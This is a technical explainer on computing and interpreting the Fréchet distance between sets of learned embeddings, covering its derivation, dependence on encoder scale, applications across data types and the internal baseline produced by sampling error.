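# Comparing Datasets with Fréchet Distance on Learned Embeddings, and Calibrating the Result with Internal Baselines

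## What does the Fréchet distance between two sets of embeddings measure?

The Fréchet distance on learned embeddings compares two collections of items, such as two sets of photographs or two bodies of text. Researchers use it to judge whether the two collections could come from the same distribution, meaning one source with one mix of content. A trained neural network first turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researcher then summarizes each collection by the average of its embeddings and a table of how the numbers vary together, and computes the distance between the two summaries, which is zero if they are identical.

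A distance above zero is harder to interpret because it has no natural unit and, on finite samples, is positive even between two random halves of one dataset. Careful users therefore also compute the distance between subsets of a single collection and use the result as an internal baseline for their main comparison. How much this baseline helps depends on which differences the distance adds up.

### Embeddings, means and covariances

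An embedding is the vector of *d* numbers that a trained network, the encoder, assigns to an item. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes a text embedding as a list of floating-point numbers and a small distance between two lists as a sign that the texts are closely related. By default, its smaller model produces 1,536 numbers per text and its larger model produces 3,072. A vector's position relative to other vectors matters more than its individual numbers, which rarely mean anything to a human reader. With a good encoder, two complaints about stale peanuts should be close together, and a review of dog food should be somewhat further away.

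A dataset of *n* items thus becomes a cloud of *n* points in a space of *d* dimensions. Its mean vector, μ, is the centre of the cloud: the average of each coordinate. Its covariance matrix, Σ, is a *d* × *d* table of how the points scatter around that centre. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other cell holds the covariance of two coordinates, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In symbols,

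$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

NIST's *Mean Vector and Covariance Matrix*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works through an example with five objects measured by length, width and height. The mean vector is (4.10, 2.08, 0.604). The variance is 0.025 for length and 0.0070 for width. Their covariance is 0.0075, which gives a correlation of about 0.57, so the longer objects tend to be wider.

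Embeddings work the same way, but with far more columns. The image classifier Inception-v3 produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so their mean has 2,048 entries and their covariance matrix has 2,098,176 distinct ones. The mean and covariance are still only a summary, so two clouds of points with quite different shapes can share both.

### The formula

Suppose the two sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. The Fréchet distance (FD) is then

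$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

In *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, Dowson and Landau (1982) derived this expression for two Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions fully determined by their mean and covariance matrix.

The mean term, ‖μ₁−μ₂‖², is the squared straight-line distance between the two centres. The terms inside the brackets describe spread. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ₁) is the total variance of the first set, or the average squared distance of its points from their centre. Tr(Σ₂) is the same for the second set. The exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root, a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. A covariance matrix has exactly one such root that is also a valid covariance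 matrix. The subtracted term measures how well the two spreads match in size and direction, and it reduces the total variance by the amount the match accounts for.

If both covariance matrices are Σ, the product inside the square root is Σ², its root is Σ, and the covariance term is Tr(Σ) + Tr(Σ) − 2Tr(Σ) = 0. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) proves the converse, that the covariance term is zero only if the two matrices are equal. So FD is zero exactly when both the means and the covariances agree.

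Bhatia, Jain and Lim also give a simpler form for matrices that commute. Two covariance matrices commute when their clouds share a set of perpendicular principal axes. The covariance term is then the squared difference between the two clouds' standard deviations along each shared axis, summed over the axes. Real datasets rarely share axes this way, but the simpler case helps explain what the term measures.

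To compute FD from two datasets:

1. Run every item of both sets through the same encoder, with the same preprocessing.
2. Average the embeddings of each set to get μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute Σ₁ and Σ₂ from the deviations around those averages.
4. Take the squared distance between the two means.
5. Take the matrix square root in the formula and its trace.
6. Add the squared distance to Tr(Σ₁) + Tr(Σ₂) and subtract twice the trace from step 5.

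Standard libraries cover the last three steps. For instance, PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* takes two means and two covariance matrices and returns FD. Like many programs, it takes the root of Σ₁Σ₂, whereas the formula above takes the root of the symmetric product. Bhatia and colleagues show that the two roots have the same trace, so the resulting FD is the same. One small numerical problem is that rounding errors can leave an imaginary component in the root of Σ₁Σ₂. The usual remedy is to keep only the real part, as *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) does when it computes FD on embeddings from three image encoders.

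The computation time depends mostly on the length of the embeddings. According to *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018), it grows as *nd*² + *d*³, where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the embedding length. Doubling *n* therefore at most doubles the time, while doubling *d* multiplies it by between four and eight.

FD, as nearly everyone reports it, is a squared distance. Dowson and Landau write the left-hand side of the formula as *d*², but later authors kept the right-hand side and dropped the square from the name. An FD of 16 therefore corresponds to a distance of 4 in the embedding space.

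### Two small examples

Take embeddings with a single number. The first set follows N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second follows N(1, 4), with mean 1 and variance 4. The means differ by 1, which contributes 1² = 1. In one dimension the matrix square root is the ordinary one, so the covariance term is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. This is also the squared difference of the standard deviations, (2 − 1)². The total is

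FD = 1 + 1 = 2.

Half of the distance comes from the shift and half from the wider spread, and nothing in the figure 2 tells them apart.

Now take embeddings with two numbers. Both sets have the same mean, and each coordinate has variance 1 in both. In the first set the two coordinates have a correlation of +0.8, in the second −0.8:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

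The mean term is zero. The product Σ₁Σ₂ has 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 in both diagonal cells and zeros elsewhere, so its root has 0.6 in both diagonal cells, with a trace of 1.2. That gives

FD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.6,

all of it from the covariance term. The picture of shared axes leads to the same place. Both clouds are ellipses tilted at 45 degrees, in opposite directions. Along one diagonal the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, along the other 0.2 and 1.8. The standard deviations differ by about 0.894 on each diagonal, the square of that is 0.8, and there are two diagonals.

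Comparing the two sets one coordinate at a time would show no difference, because every average and variance agrees. The sets differ only in which values occur together, and FD detects this because it uses the whole covariance matrix, not just its diagonal. Weak correlations contribute much less. With correlations of +0.1 and −0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.02, because for small correlations the contribution grows with the square of the difference.

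### Moving one cloud onto the other

The formula may look arbitrary, but it solves a concrete problem. FD is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians fitted to the embedding sets: the lowest average cost of moving one Gaussian onto the other, if moving a point costs the square of the distance it travels. (It shares only its name with the Fréchet distance between curves, which is the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog walk two given paths from start to finish.)

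The derivation is short. Pair each point *x* of the first Gaussian with a point *y* of the second. Multiplying out the square, the average cost of the pairing is

$$E\|x-y\|^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(M),$$

where *M* holds the covariances between the coordinates of *x* and those of its partner *y*. Only *M* depends on who gets paired with whom, so the cheapest pairing is the one with the largest Tr(*M*). There is a ceiling on this. The covariance matrix of *x* and *y* taken jointly has to be a possible one, with no negative variance in any direction. Bhatia and colleagues show that under this constraint the largest value of Tr(*M*) is exactly the trace of the matrix root in the formula. Put it in, and the result is FD.

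That argument doesn't require *x* and *y* to be Gaussian, because the upper bound on Tr(*M*) applies to any two distributions with those means and covariances. FD is therefore a lower bound on the transport distance between the actual embedding distributions, which may be much larger. A large FD means that the distributions differ by at least that much, but a small FD doesn't rule out differences that the means and covariances don't capture.

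For two Gaussians, the move with the smallest average squared displacement is a shift of the centre combined with a linear stretch, and FD is that average (Lee and Kim, 2026, *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*). In the one-dimensional example, the move takes *x* to 1 + 2*x*. This moves each point by 1 + *x*, and the average of (1 + *x*)² is 2, as before.

Squared lengths add up over perpendicular directions, so FD does too, and Lee and Kim use this to measure how much each direction in the embedding space contributes to a given value. In one case, they compare photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Inception features, FD was 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions contributed 24.0% of it, and along that direction the mean of the generated pictures was shifted towards simpler scenes with one main subject.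 On the next two directions the means coincided and only the spread differed, with the generated set having 0.56 times the variance of the photographs on one and 1.16 times on the other. These three directions together contributed 30.3% of the distance, and the rest was spread over the other 2,045. As in the one-dimensional example, FD increases when the mean shifts and when the generated set has either too little or too much variety.

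### Why the value has no fixed unit

FD inherits its scale from the encoder. Multiply every embedding by two and the gap between the means doubles, so its square grows fourfold. Variances and covariances grow fourfold as well, and so does the matrix root, since it is the root of a product of two matrices that have each grown fourfold. The whole expression is four times what it was. In the one-dimensional example the distributions become N(0, 4) and N(2, 16), and FD goes from 2 to 4 + 4 = 8. Yet nothing about the data has changed, and any two items are exactly as similar, relative to the rest, as they were. (Moving both clouds by the same amount, or rotating both in the same way, leaves FD alone.)

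The scale of FD depends on the encoder. Some encoders rescale every vector to length one, so FD cannot exceed 4 for any pair of datasets. Others don't limit vector length and produce FDs in the tens or hundreds. An FD of 0.3 from one encoder could easily reflect a bigger difference than an FD of 30 from another.

*HistoFID* (2026), a study of encoders for pathology images, measured how much the scale of the distance varies between encoders. For the same comparison within a patient cohort, six encoders gave raw distances from 5.9 to 175.2, a factor of about thirty. This spread came from the size and variance of the features rather than the length of the embeddings, even though longer vectors add more terms to the sum. Virchow2, with 1,280 numbers per image, gave the largest distance, while Inception-v3, with 2,048, gave one of the smallest.

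The scale of FD can differ even between versions of a single encoder. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image corpus, compares variants of the image encoder DINOv2 with and without "registers", an addition that suppresses unusually large values in its feature maps. The variants with registers produce features over a much smaller range, and the scale of FD changes as a result, but the ranking of image generators stays largely the same across variants. A threshold such as "below 10 is close" therefore has no meaning without the encoder's name and version and a known comparison on the same scale.

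### From a formula for Gaussians to a score for images

Dowson and Landau published the formula in 1982 as a result about Gaussians, 35 years before it was used on learned features. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, independently derived the covariance part while working on a different problem in probability theory. They learned of Dowson and Landau's paper only when their own was in proof.

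Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) took that step in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Most of their paper is about training generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They also needed a way to score the generated images, and the popular Inception Score didn't compare them with real ones. They instead passed both generated and real images through Inception-v3, took the 2,048 values of its last pooling layer for each image, and computed FD between the two sets, using 50,000 generated images. They named the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

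They stopped at means and covariances "for practical reasons". Two distributions are equal if all functions in a rich enough family have the same averages under both. Polynomials of the features are one such family, and means and covariances cover the first two degrees. They then assumed Gaussian features, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance and so assumes the least beyond them. This is a modelling choice and doesn't describe the features exactly. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that the Inception features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero, which no Gaussian would produce.

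To test whether FID rises as images get worse, Heusel and colleagues took 50,000 random pictures from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and damaged them by increasing amounts with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks. In a sixth test, they replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of the faces with pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes of object. FID against the full, undamaged dataset rose with the amount of damage or replacement in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. This contrast may partly reflect the set-up, since Bińkowski and colleagues found that the Inception Score performed better in similar tests. They also confirmed that FID rises with the damage.

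All six tests compared a collection of real photographs with an altered version of itself, and none involved a generator. The ImageNet test in particular is effectively a dataset comparison, because it measures the distance between a set and a version of it in which a known share of the items comes from somewhere else. However, even the smallest contamination replaced a quarter of the faces with images of things like crabs and trucks, and an auditor usually has to worry about much subtler differences.

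## How is it used to compare datasets of text, images and other data?

The FD formula treats its two inputs alike, so neither has to come from a generator, and it works with any encoder that turns items into vectors. Most of the researchers who first applied FD to data other than images still wanted to score generators. To test whether the score worked on their kind of data, some of them compared one real dataset with another. Uses without any generator, such as a search for re-released collections of medical photographs, came later. Few of these studies report an internal baseline, and how much that matters depends on what they conclude.

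### Text

In April 2018, Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues applied FD to text in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, to their knowledge for the first time. Their encoder, InferSent, turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers. They trained a range of text generators on a corpus of 200,000 one-sentence news summaries, then computed FD between 10,000 sentences from each generator and 10,000 from the test set. They also scored real sentences from the training set in the same way and got an FD of 0.4193. This score is an internal baseline, though they didn't call it one, because it compares real text with real text from the same corpus.

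The best autoencoder (a generator that learns to compress and rebuild sentences) scored 0.6562, and a plain language model scored 0.6267. A generator that reproduced the corpus perfectly would still score about 0.42, so nearly two thirds of the best autoencoder's distance does not come from its mistakes.

Two months later, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tested the measure more thoroughly in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*. One of their experiments compared datasets drawn from MultiNLI, a collection of English sentences labelled by topic or genre. They sampled sentences from only some of the topics in its training set, then computed FD on InferSent embeddings between this sample and the development set, which covers all the topics. FD rose steeply as they removed topics. BLEU, the usual score at the time, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference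 text, did not reflect the change. The same set-up with every topic included would give an internal baseline.

Two other sentence encoders produced similar curves, and Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that FD is robust to the choice of encoder. This applies only to the shape of the curves, not to the values, because they had to multiply some of the distances by ten to fit them on the same plot. FD also rose when they deleted many words at random, but it reacted less than BLEU when they shuffled the words, perhaps because InferSent's last step discards most information about position. In their main comparison of generators, trained on 600,000 sentences from a related collection, the best FD was 0.273. They reported a human rating for real sentences, 4.27 out of 5, but no FD, so we can't tell how much of the 0.273 would remain if real sentences replaced the generated ones.

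*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that FD computed with the Universal Sentence Encoder was sensitive to sentence length, and addresses this by making every compared model match the length distribution of the real data. The problem matters even more for datasets than for generators, because two corpora on the same subject could easily differ in sentence length. Someone comparing them would want to match lengths first, or at least check how much of the distance disappears when they do.

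In *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used FD to compare the replies of dialogue systems with real ones on six corpora. They joined each query to its reply, embedded the pair with the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and judged FD by whether it ranked the systems as human raters did. With RoBERTa, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 1.00 on all six. On one corpus where RoBERTa reached 1.00, BERT reached only 0.40, which suggests that the choice of encoder matters. Each corpus had only 60 to 150 samples, far fewer than the 768 numbers that the base versions of both models produce per text. The paper reports no internal baseline. One corpus includes human-written replies among its "systems", and their distance from the real replies would have been close to such a baseline, but the paper reports only correlations.

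Their printed formula also lacks the square on the mean term, as does the formula in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022). That paper applies FD to sets of candidate and reference texts and also computes p-values, which is slow because of the matrix square roots. The missing square may only be a typesetting error, but if the code omits it too, the results are not comparable with other FDs, even on the same encoder.

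By 2025 FD was a routine option for synthetic text. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text in high-stakes domains, computes it alongside MAUVE, a score that clusters the embeddings and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. Other recent comparisons of text collections use different distances but run into the same question of scale:

- *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares 3,137 synthetic case notes with 62,901 real ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on average pairwise similarities, is 0.024 on embeddings from the encoder BGE-Large. That looks small, yet recall, which measures how much of the real notes' variety the synthetic ones cover, is only 0.144.
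- *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) measures how far synthetic texts, including chatbot prompts, lie from the private texts they imitate. For reference, it also gives the distance for 3,000 texts from unrelated datasets. This marks the far end of the scale, as an internal baseline marks the near end.
- *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) builds a table of embedding similarities between AI benchmarks and simply enters 1.0 for each benchmark's similarity to itself. Two random halves of a benchmark would probably score lower, and that lower figure is the one to hold the other entries against.

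### Images

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,135,082 skin images from 29 public collections. They trained eleven encoders on these images, combined the encoders' outputs into one vector of 1,024 numbers per image, scaled each vector to length one and computed FD for all 406 pairs of collections.

They interpret pairs with distances near zero as subsets or re-releases of the same data. These pairs include Fitzpatrick17k (16,574 images) and SkinCAP (4,000), as well as CAN5600 and CAN2000, two sets of clinical pictures from the web. The 2017 edition of a yearly skin-lesion challenge is also very close to the archive of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. If someone trains a classifier on one dataset in such a pair and tests it on the other, the test is closer to an internal test than to the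 external one it appears to be.

Two collections can have a near-zero FD without sharing any images, for example if they are independent samples from the same clinics. Only matching the images one by one can show whether any are shared. The warning about external tests applies either way, because new images from the same source are still an easy test.

Gröger and colleagues also average each collection's FD to all the others and call the result its uniqueness. PH2 and MED-NODE stand out, and the researchers recommend them as "high-value assets" for testing classifiers. They are also the two smallest collections, with 200 and 170 images, while the largest has 412,038. FD tends to be too high on small samples. One reason is that 200 images can vary in at most 199 directions, so PH2's covariance matrix has zero variance in the other 825, whatever the images look like. The researchers attribute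 the distance to tightly controlled photography and unusual lesions, which may well contribute. Measuring the uniqueness of 200 random images from one of the large collections would help show how much sample size matters.

The atlas has no such baseline for FD, but it has one for another score. To measure how much new information each year's images add, it computes their average distance to the most similar older images. For each year, it then draws 200 random samples of the same size from the older images and divides the real score by the samples' average score. A ratio near 1 means that the new images are no more novel than a random sample of the older ones. The same method would work for uniqueness.

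Image comparisons also depend on the encoder. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* tests whether FD between real and synthetic images predicts the performance of a classifier trained on the synthetic ones. If smaller distances went with better classifiers, the correlation should be strongly negative. Across five datasets, it was −0.96 with ResNet-18, 0.11 with DINOv2 and 0.52 with CLIP. Five points are very few for a correlation, and the raw distances include an internal baseline that would differ between datasets.

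### Images against captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Researchers often use only the image encoder, as in the test above. But because both encoders produce vectors in the same space, researchers can also compute FD between a set of images and a set of texts.

*Fill the Gap* (Role, Meyer and Amblard, 2025) measures the FD between 2,500 photographs from COCO and their captions. It was 287.1 with CLIP, 1.39 with a similar model called SigLIP, and 0.72 with LLM2CLIP, which uses a large language model as its text encoder. On 2,500 pairs from another collection, the values were 280.86, 1.35 and 0.57. Since the captions describe the same photographs, these distances come from the encoders rather than from differences in subject matter. The encoders place images and texts in separate regions,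 which is known as the modality gap.

The difference between 287.1 and 1.39 seems to be mostly due to scale. FD between vectors of length one can't exceed 4, so the CLIP vectors must have been longer. *Cross the Gap* (2025) scales CLIP's vectors to length one and finds a distance of 0.82 between the average image vector and the average caption vector on COCO. The mean term of FD is the square of this distance, or 0.67. The full FD would then be between 0.67 and 4, which could be lower or higher than SigLIP's 1.39. Role and colleagues themselves warn that Euclidean distances can mislead when the scales differ.

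The same problem affects their remedy. They replace the embeddings with coordinates from a spectral method, which arranges items by their similarities, and FD drops to about zero for all three models. But if the method's eigenvectors have length one, as is usual, the new coordinates are so small that FD couldn't exceed 0.1 even with the most coordinates per item they tried. Their retrieval tests are better evidence that the method works. When they used CLIP on COCO and searched a mixed collection with an image, its caption was never among the top 20 results before the change, but it was about 70% of the time afterwards.

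Some studies measure the gap by the means alone. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) defines it as the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which is FD's mean term. This measure can miss much of the difference between the two sets. In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), training a CLIP model from scratch only slightly increased the distance between the two averages, yet a linear classifier could then separate its image and text vectors perfectly.

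In practice, this means comparing images with images and texts with texts. For none of their distances do Role and colleagues give a baseline within one modality, such as the distance between two halves of the photographs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.72 would remain without any gap.

### Search results, molecules and other data

*Fréchet Distance for Offline Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems with Sparse Labels* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2024) uses FD to evaluate search engines. In the MS MARCO collection, human judges have marked only one relevant passage for most queries, so a search engine that returns an equally good but unmarked passage gets no credit. FD avoids this by comparing all the returned passages, as a set, with all the marked ones. The paper embeds the passages with a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, tuned on MS MARCO.

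Across 12 search methods tested on 6,980 queries, FD for the top ten results ranged from 4.410 for BM25, a classic word-matching method, to 0.964 for SPLADE, a learned one. The order broadly agreed with the standard score, which is higher when a method places the marked passage nearer the top. The two measures agreed less well for the top result alone. DeepCT and ColBERT V2 both had an FD of 1.453, although their standard scores were 0.242 and 0.344. Arabzadeh and Clarke also resampled the queries 1,000 times to get a confidence interval for each method. These intervals show how much a score depends on the choice of queries, but not what score a perfect method would get, which one could estimate by comparing the marked passages for half of the queries with those for the other half.

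*Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018) introduced a version of the distance for evaluating generators of candidate drug molecules. Its encoder, ChemNet, is a network trained to predict the biological activity of molecules. Two benchmarks, GuacaMol and MOSES, made the score standard, but researchers don't always use the same reference set. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) notes that some compare the generated molecules with the training data and others with held-out test data. *GuacaMol* (2018) uses the training set. MOSES has about 1.7 million training molecules and two test sets of 176,000 each, according to *Generative Chemical Transformer* (2021), and computes its scores on 10,000 generated molecules, according to *Cometh* (2024).

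MOSES's results tables include a row for the training set alongside the generators. When the training set is compared with the ordinary test set, that row works as an internal baseline, like the real-data score for news summaries. The other test set contains only molecules whose core structures, or scaffolds, never occur in the training data, so the training row instead measures a real difference between two datasets. A generator that had learned the training data perfectly would show the same difference. *Chemical Language Model Linker* (2024) leaves out the score because it is highly sensitive to sample size and to how the software pads the molecules' text representation.

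The method has spread to video and protein structures, as Lee and Kim describe, and to music and speech. *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation* (2026) examines how well the distance tracks the quality of synthetic voices.

### Ranking, finding duplicates and claiming a match

Researchers use these distances to conclude that one pair of datasets is more similar than another, that one dataset repeats another, or that two datasets match.

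Scores can be ranked without knowing the internal baseline if it is about the same for every pair, because it then raises all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. The search-engine comparison comes close to meeting this condition, with one encoder, one reference set and the same queries throughout. The uniqueness scores in the dermatology atlas don't, because the collections differ in size by a factor of more than 2,000. Even when a ranking is sound, the ratios between its scores mean little. In the news-summary experiment, one autoencoder scored 1.2440, which is 1.9 times the best one's score of 0.6562. After subtracting the baseline of 0.4193 from both, the ratio is about 3.5.

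In a search for duplicate datasets, FD only needs to identify likely pairs. Whoever runs the search can then compare the items directly, so a false alarm does little harm. An exact copy scores zero, with no sampling error, because both sets contain the same items, and a near copy should score noticeably lower than other pairs. An internal baseline would still help. Two separate samples from one source should score around the baseline, so a value well below it suggests that the sets share items.

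The claim that two datasets match is different because it depends on a single distance being close to zero. There is no list of other pairs to compare that distance with, and no later check would catch a mistake. LAION-mi, a benchmark for detecting whether an image was in a generator's training data, required a claim of this kind about its two halves. Even a perfect match doesn't score zero, so a reader who saw the 0.42 for the news summaries without its label could easily mistake it for a difference.

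## Why do two random halves of one dataset not score zero?

Sampling error alone can produce a distance like the 0.42 between real news summaries. Two random halves of a dataset contain different items, so their means and covariances differ slightly. FD adds up the squares of these differences to give the internal baseline. For Gaussian data, a short derivation gives the baseline's expected size.

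### Why the errors don't cancel

If we draw two samples of 100 numbers each from N(0, 1), each sample mean will miss the true mean of 0 by about 0.1. Over many repetitions, the gap between the two sample means averages zero because positive and negative gaps cancel. But FD squares the gap, so gaps of +0.14 and −0.14 both add about 0.02. The two standard deviations also differ by chance, and their squared gap adds another 0.01 on average. FD therefore averages about 0.03, even though both samples come from the same distribution.

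Bińkowski and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the true distance is zero, the estimate can be too high but never too low, because it can't be negative. FD is like a bowl whose lowest point, at zero, is where the two summaries agree, so an error in any direction moves the estimate up the side.

Rippl, Munk and Sturm (2015) prove in *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* that the first derivative of FD is zero where the two Gaussians are equal, so small estimation errors affect FD only through their squares. These errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* as the sample size *n* grows, so their squares, and therefore the baseline, shrink in proportion to 1/*n*.

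When the distributions really differ, sampling error can lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose the second sample comes from N(1, 1), so that the true FD is 1. The gap between the sample means is then 1 + *e*, where *e* is the sampling error, and its square is 1 + 2*e* + *e*². The term 2*e* averages to zero, but with 100 numbers per sample it typically moves the estimate up or down by 0.28, while *e*² raises it by only 0.02 on average. In one dimension, the upward error therefore hardly matters once there is a real difference. But embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each dimension and each pair of dimensions adds its own squared error.

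### The expected baseline, step by step

We draw two independent samples of *n* items from one Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvalues of Σ, written λ₁ to λ_d, are the variances of the Gaussian along its *d* perpendicular principal axes, and they add up to Tr(Σ). Rotating both samples in the same way leaves FD unchanged, so we can use those axes as coordinates. In these coordinates, Σ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

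1. **The means.** Along axis *i*, a sample mean has variance λᵢ/*n*. The gap between two independent sample means has twice that variance, which is also its average square. Summed over all the axes, the means contribute 2Tr(Σ)/*n*.

2. **The errors in the covariances.** Each cell of a sample covariance matrix has its own error. For Gaussian data, a classical result that Rippl and colleagues use gives the variance of the error in cell (*i*, *j*) as λᵢλⱼ(1+δᵢⱼ)/*n*. Here δᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so diagonal cells have double the variance that the product λᵢλⱼ alone would give them. The gap between the two samples' cells, Δᵢⱼ, again has twice the variance of a single error.

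3. **From covariance errors to FD.** FD compares standard deviations, not variances. Along a single axis, a small change Δ in the variance changes the standard deviation by Δ/(2√λ), and the square of that is Δ²/(4λ). Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive the version for whole matrices. Written for the gap between two samples, it is

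$$\text{covariance term}\;\approx\;\frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{\Delta_{ij}^2}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

4. **The average.** Replace each Δᵢⱼ² by its average, 2λᵢλⱼ(1+δᵢⱼ)/*n*, and add the contribution of the means:

$$E[\text{internal baseline}]\;\approx\;\frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j(1+\delta_{ij})}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

If the samples have different sizes, *n* and *m*, the average of 1/*n* and 1/*m* replaces 1/*n* in this formula. If one side is a known distribution, it has no sampling error, so the baseline halves.

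When all the eigenvalues equal 1, the formula reduces to counting. Each of the *d* coordinates of the mean adds 2/*n*. Each of the *d*(*d*+1)/2 distinct entries of the covariance matrix adds 1/*n*. The total is

$$\frac{2d}{n}+\frac{d(d+1)}{2n}=\frac{d(d+5)}{2n}.$$

The number of covariance entries grows with the square of *d*, so the baseline does too. In one dimension the baseline is 3/*n*, which gives the 0.03 in the example above when *n* = 100. Two thirds of that comes from the means, but their share soon becomes negligible as *d* grows.

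### An example with 512 dimensions

For *d* = 512 and *n* = 10,000, the expected baseline between two samples from the same distribution is 512 × 517 / 20,000, or about 13.2. Sampling error in the means contributes only 0.1 of this. The rest comes from sampling error in the 131,328 distinct entries of the covariance matrix, each of which adds 0.0001 on average.

The value hardly varies between pairs of samples. Its standard deviation is about √(*d*(*d*+9))/*n*, here 0.05, because a sum of more than a hundred thousand small squared errors is very stable. Someone who repeats the comparison with fresh samples will get 13.2 again, give or take 0.1, and could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy. Bińkowski and colleagues warn practitioners about this.

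Larger samples lower the baseline, but slowly. With ten times as many items, 100,000 per sample, it falls to 1.3. At the same sample size, an encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers per item, again with a variance of 1 in every direction, raises the baseline to 21. Bringing that below 1 would take about 2.1 million items per sample.

Real images behave the same way. Bińkowski and colleagues drew samples from the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and computed FID between them 100 times at each sample size. At *n* = 10,000, the full size of the test set, the average FID was still about 8.1, with a standard deviation below 0.5, and was still falling as *n* grew. An unbiased estimate of MMD on the same features was essentially zero by *n* = 2,000, so a real difference between the two sets is unlikely to explain much of the 8.1.

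They also scored real test images from two other collections, using 25,000 images. FID was 2.49 for photographs of bedrooms and 2.25 for the celebrity faces of CelebA, while the MMD score rounded to 0.000 for both. If the CIFAR-10 FID shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, it should be about 3.2 at 25,000 images. The other two values may be lower because bedrooms and faces vary less than CIFAR-10's ten classes of objects and animals.

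*Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) reports a similar experiment on four image datasets. It compares the test images with random samples of the training images, drawn 50 times, and concludes that FID has "high bias, but small variance".

### What the eigenvalues do

So far every direction has had the same variance. Embeddings of real data usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, which lowers the baseline because the fraction λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ+λⱼ) is always smaller than the smaller of the two eigenvalues. A few high-variance directions therefore can't offset many low-variance ones. For example, pairing a direction of variance 8 with one of variance 0.53 gives a fraction of only about 0.50.

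The table compares four ways of distributing a total variance of 512 over 512 dimensions, with 10,000 items per sample.

| How the variance is spread | Expected baseline |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all 512 directions | 13.2 |
| Half in 32 directions, half in the other 480 | 8.2 |
| All of it in 32 directions | 0.95 |
| All of it in one direction | 0.15 |

The means contribute 0.1 in every row because their contribution depends only on the total variance. The rest of the baseline depends on how many directions share that variance. If *r* directions share a total variance *T* equally, the baseline is *T*(*r*+5)/(2*n*), so for a fixed total it grows linearly with *r*. The baseline grows with *d*² when each added dimension also adds its own variance.

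For a given total variance *T*, the baseline is largest when the variance is spread evenly across all directions and smallest when it lies in a single direction. The baseline under the Gaussian formula therefore lies between 3*T*/*n* and *T*(*d*+5)/(2*n*), and *T* is easy to compute. If an encoder returns 1,536 numbers per text and scales every vector to length one, *T* can't exceed 1, so the baseline with 10,000 texts per sample is at most about 0.077. Random sampling could therefore account for all of an FD of 0.05 on such embeddings, where the maximum is 4.

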